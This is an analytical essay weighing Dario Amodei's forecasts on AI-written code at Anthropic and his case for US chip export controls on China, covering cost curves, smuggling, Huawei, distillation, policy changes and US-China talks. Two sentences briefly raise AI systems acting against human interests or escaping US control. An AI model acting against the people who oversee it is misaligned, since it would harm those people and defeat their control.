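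Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relates that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. The study appeared ten days before Anthropic filed its plan to list its shares, when evidence that its product could replace junior staff was also good advertising. The suspicion is reasonable, but the fall in the junior share is large, and Anthropic had some reason to play it down because its chief executive was already being criticized over jobs.

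Anthropic has also gathered evidence from elsewhere, which shows milder effects. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Peter McCrory, an author of both studies, wrote in an analysis covered by Fortune (2026) in July that he had so far seen no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. None of this evidence shows anything close to the 90 percent fall in demand for engineers at the far end of Amodei's scale.

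### The verdict on each reading

| Whose code | 90 percent by 10 September 2025 | Essentially all by 10 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | False. The share was about 50 percent a month later. | Not reached. The stated share was just over 80 percent in May. |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Possibly true, but Anthropic published no measurement. | Perhaps close, and probably true of some teams. |
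| The software industry | False by a wide margin. | Not reached. Most businesses were at 20 to 40 percent in January. |

The first column is the fairer test, because Amodei hedged the twelve-month prediction with "may". A prediction hedged that way can't be proved false if the event doesn't happen, though it can still be a poor guide. If the AI-written share of merged code at Anthropic rose steadily from Redwood's figure of 50 percent in October to 80 percent in May, it was about 70 percent in March 2026, and people were still writing up to 30 percent of the code at the company that made the tool.

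## The argument for chip export controls on China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The first rules covered chips that exceeded limits on processing power and on interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data). Allen explains in *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that Nvidia then developed the H800, a weaker version of its H100, to stay within those limits. Washington banned the H800 a year later. In March 2025 Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is less efficient for training models but good at running them.

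DeepSeek's success made people ask whether the controls worked. The company was less than two years old when it released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Its iPhone app overtook ChatGPT's within a week, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $6 million.

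Froman said that some people now wanted to drop the controls and others wanted to double down. Amodei wanted to double down. He had made the case six weeks earlier in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and together the essay and the conversation give an argument in six steps:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls about fourfold a year, while spending on the best models rises about tenfold.
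2. DeepSeek was an ordinary point on that falling cost curve.
3. Wherever the curve is, more chips buy a better model.
4. Clusters of millions of chips are too large to smuggle.
5. Chinese chips are about four years behind and will need ten or twenty years to catch up.
6. Whoever leads in AI during that time will have military and economic dominance.

### Falling costs and rising budgets

The fourfold figure is Amodei's guess. His team had measured a fall of about 1.68-fold a year in 2020, but that counted only better algorithms, and he thought progress had sped up since. At fourfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today costs $1 billion / 4², or about $62 million, in two years. Suppose the leading company raises its budget tenfold a year while export controls hold a rival to $1 billion:

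| Years from now | Cost of today's $1 billion model | Leader's budget | Rival's budget | Rival's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| 1 | $250 million | $10 billion | $1 billion | Tenfold |
| 2 | $62 million | $100 billion | $1 billion | Hundredfold |

The rival and the leader get the same efficiency gains, so the gains cancel out, and the rival's shortfall after t years is a factor of 10^t. This is why Amodei thought cheaper training made the controls more important. The rival can soon afford what used to be a frontier model, but by then the leader is applying the same techniques with a far larger budget.

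The performance gap grows more slowly than the spending gap because scores rise with the logarithm of training. In the essay's illustration, each tenfold shortfall in training lowers the score on important coding tasks by 20 percentage points. The leader's effective training grows fortyfold a year and the rival's fourfold, so the rival needs log 40 / log 4, or about 2.7 years, to reach the level the leader reaches in one.

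Neither growth rate in the table can last. A third year at the same rate would take the leader's budget to $1 trillion, more than the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026, according to Chan's testimony to a House committee that April. Chinese companies can also still increase their budgets under the controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, compared with an average of about $160 billion for each of the four American companies. Chan attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls, so some of the gap would exist without the controls.

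### Was DeepSeek on the curve?

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. A year of normal progress should cut the cost of training an equally good model about fourfold. He judged V3 to be about twofold worse on the scaling curve, so an eightfold lower cost would be "on trend". Eight times V3's $6 million cost is $48 million, which fits his statement that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic has never published the exact figure, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exact ratio.

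He also objected to comparing DeepSeek's $6 million, which covers one training run, with the billions that American companies spend in total. Allen also points out that DeepSeek's figure left out the hundreds of experiments before the final run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion. But it worried him that a Chinese company had, for the first time, matched the engineering innovations of the leading American ones.

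Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek hadn't been much more short of chips than its American competitors, so scarcity couldn't explain its ingenuity. His reply weakens DeepSeek's success as evidence against the controls, but it also means they had barely constrained the company by the end of 2024, so its success couldn't be evidence for them either.

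### Five million smuggled chips

Amodei thought DeepSeek had obtained some of its chips through smuggling. The reported 50,000 chips were a mix of H20s, which were legal, H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the ban, and H100s, which were never legal to sell to China. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the rules.

Amodei's argument allows for some smuggling, as long as it can't keep up with the size of the clusters. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and by 2030 a leading model could need millions. He wrote that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

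Amodei understated the price of smuggled chips at the Council when he told Louise Shelley, an expert on illicit trade, that five million would be worth "like, $20 billion", or $4,000 each. His essay implies $20,000 each, which makes five million worth $100 billion. Anthropic valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million in its submission to the White House, which would make five million worth almost $118 billion. Twenty billion dollars is about right for one million chips. The mistake weakened his argument, because the larger sum is much harder to hide.

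Smugglers can still bring many chips into China over time. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At $20,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $2.8 billion, which is more than Amodei thought a country could hide, though the number of chips is still far short of millions.

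Nvidia and Anthropic argued publicly about chip smuggling in spring 2025. In a post defending the diffusion rule, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia told CNBC that these were "tall tales" and that nobody moves large, heavy, sensitive electronics that way. Nvidia was arguing against tighter rules, but its point lends some support to Amodei's claim that a big cluster is hard to smuggle.

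A more serious possibility is that a company in a third country buys chips legally and passes them on. On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that they also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), two House committees were also looking into possible diversion but had not established that any had occurred.

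### A large gap in chips and a small one in models

According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an analysis in 2026 that estimated the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, at 4 percent of Nvidia's that year and 2 percent in 2027. The comparison is between two manufacturers, so it does not show China's total computing capacity, which also includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent.

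The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). At Amodei's growth rates, a seven-month lag corresponds to a shortfall of 40^(7/12), or about ninefold, in effective training. Huawei's 4 percent would be a twenty-five-fold shortfall. This comparison is crude, but it suggests that Chinese laboratories benefit considerably from something other than Chinese chips.

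In a paper of 14 May 2026, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and attributed the closeness of Chinese models to American ones to talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accused the company of refusing to consider contradictory evidence. The criticism has some merit, because if Anthropic counts a large gap as proof that the controls work and a small gap as proof of cheating, it's hard to see what result would count against them. But the loopholes and distillation are real, and governments and companies are fighting over them.

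Distillation is common in the industry and needs no smuggled hardware, because the stronger model's answers arrive over the internet. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In January 2025, Amodei had declined to take a position on distillation and took DeepSeek at its word about how it trained its models.

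A company that distils another company's model still needs chips to train its own model and to serve customers, and so does a spy who steals a finished model. Distillation and theft weaken the link between chips and capability, but they don't remove it.

A Chinese laboratory can more simply rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country, so the hardware never enters China. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has reason to complain, but its forecast is some of the best evidence for Amodei's claim that chips matter, because it suggests that one of China's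 strongest laboratories doesn't think cleverness can replace them.

### Huawei and the middle-tier countries

The diffusion rule put most developed countries in its top tier and countries under restrictions, such as China and Russia, in its bottom tier. Froman worried that everyone outside the top tier would buy from China, which would end up running most of the world's AI infrastructure.

Amodei answered that middle-tier countries could have a very large number of American chips. The companies hosting them only had to guarantee that they weren't fronts for China and weren't passing the chips, or the computing done on them, to China. He added that Huawei was a poor alternative, because Nvidia was about four years ahead of it. In an earlier op-ed with Matt Pottinger, which the DeepSeek essay quotes, he had written that there was no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China. Huawei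 can't supply its home market, so it is unlikely to take over the market in Froman's middle tier soon.

The objection is stronger over a longer period, and Amodei half accepted it. He said the controls would probably stimulate China's chip industry, but he expected the gap to take ten or twenty years to close and thought the next ten mattered most. His argument depends on his forecast of a "country of geniuses" by about 2029. If he's right, it matters little whether Huawei catches up in 2040, but if such systems don't arrive until then, the United States may have used up its advantage early and helped create a competitor.

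Huang argues for selling chips to China because a ban gives Huawei a protected home market to grow in. He says America risks repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile networks that Huawei came to supply in much of the world. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei questioned whether selling chips spreads American influence and compared the policy to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", Analytics India Magazine reported.

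The evidence so far gives Huang's argument little support. In early 2026, the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20. In the quarter to 26 July, H200 shipments to customers based in China accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions had kept Nvidia from selling everything its licences allowed. So Beijing was protecting Huawei's market even when Washington allowed sales. Huang could answer that earlier American bans led Beijing to do so.

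Each man's company would gain from the policy he recommends. Nvidia wants access to a market that Huang valued at $50 billion, and Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. People's Daily Online accused Anthropic of this motive in the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). But Anthropic has also turned away business. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for the company that it had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world.

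### From better models to dominance

Amodei's essay described two possible outcomes. If China gets millions of chips, both countries will have AI that is smarter than almost all humans, and China could direct more of its talent, capital and industry to military uses. If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a while. They might then make their lead last, because AI can help build better AI. He added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in medicine or science. But the same chips serve both purposes, so a chip ban would restrict both.

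Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the rest of his argument more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and lists factors that get little attention in the argument, including manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

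This is the weakest step in Amodei's argument. He says companies are slow to adopt AI. Armies are probably slower, and a seven-month lead leaves little time to re-equip one. The lead would have to compound through AI research done by AI before it could decide a war. That may happen, but nobody has shown how large a head start it would take. China might also act before the lead became permanent, perhaps over Taiwan, where a conflict would cut off the chips that Amodei's forecast depends on.

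Amodei has a reply to the charge that he is promoting a race. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward, and nothing would stop them. A clear lead would at least give one side room to slow down, though it might not do so.

### What Washington did

The Trump administration at first moved away from Amodei's advice. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) noted that the diffusion rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The withdrawal removed the guarantees Amodei had relied on in his answer to Froman, and the November 2026 rule on remote use restores only some of them.

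In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. Anthropic had asked for this a month earlier. In July the government said it would grant the licences after all. About six months later it approved sales of the H200, on conditions that included adequate supply in the US, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). China could then legally buy a better chip than it could when Amodei, less than a year earlier, called the controls America's most important security policy.

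Policy began to tighten again in late 2026. In November, during the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China. Congress was meanwhile preparing to attach three bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, had reported China's objections to the plan in July. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to check their location.

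Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The defence bill still had to pass. On 1 December, Trump had played down the Blackwell curbs while defending Huang, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*.

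Amodei's position has broadened. In a policy statement on 27 July 2026 he said, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." In September he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. But in another 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he listed export controls among several measures that "are not enough" and called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, with government power to block their release.

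### Talks with Beijing

Froman also asked about the dialogue on AI that the Biden administration had started with China. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei says he supported it but was "not especially optimistic". He found it hard to imagine either side slowing down much because the technology had so much economic and military value, perhaps more than everything else put together. He had more hope for a narrow agreement on AI systems that act against human interests, like the limited agreements on nuclear safety. He said wider cooperation might be possible if there were strong evidence that this danger was imminent.

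Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, while Senate Democrats pressed Trump over export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Axios reported that the United States then announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks.

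An incident channel and a promise of human control are close to the narrow cooperation Amodei thought possible. Neither measure limits how fast the two countries develop AI, and the American rule on remote use of chips took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen talks.
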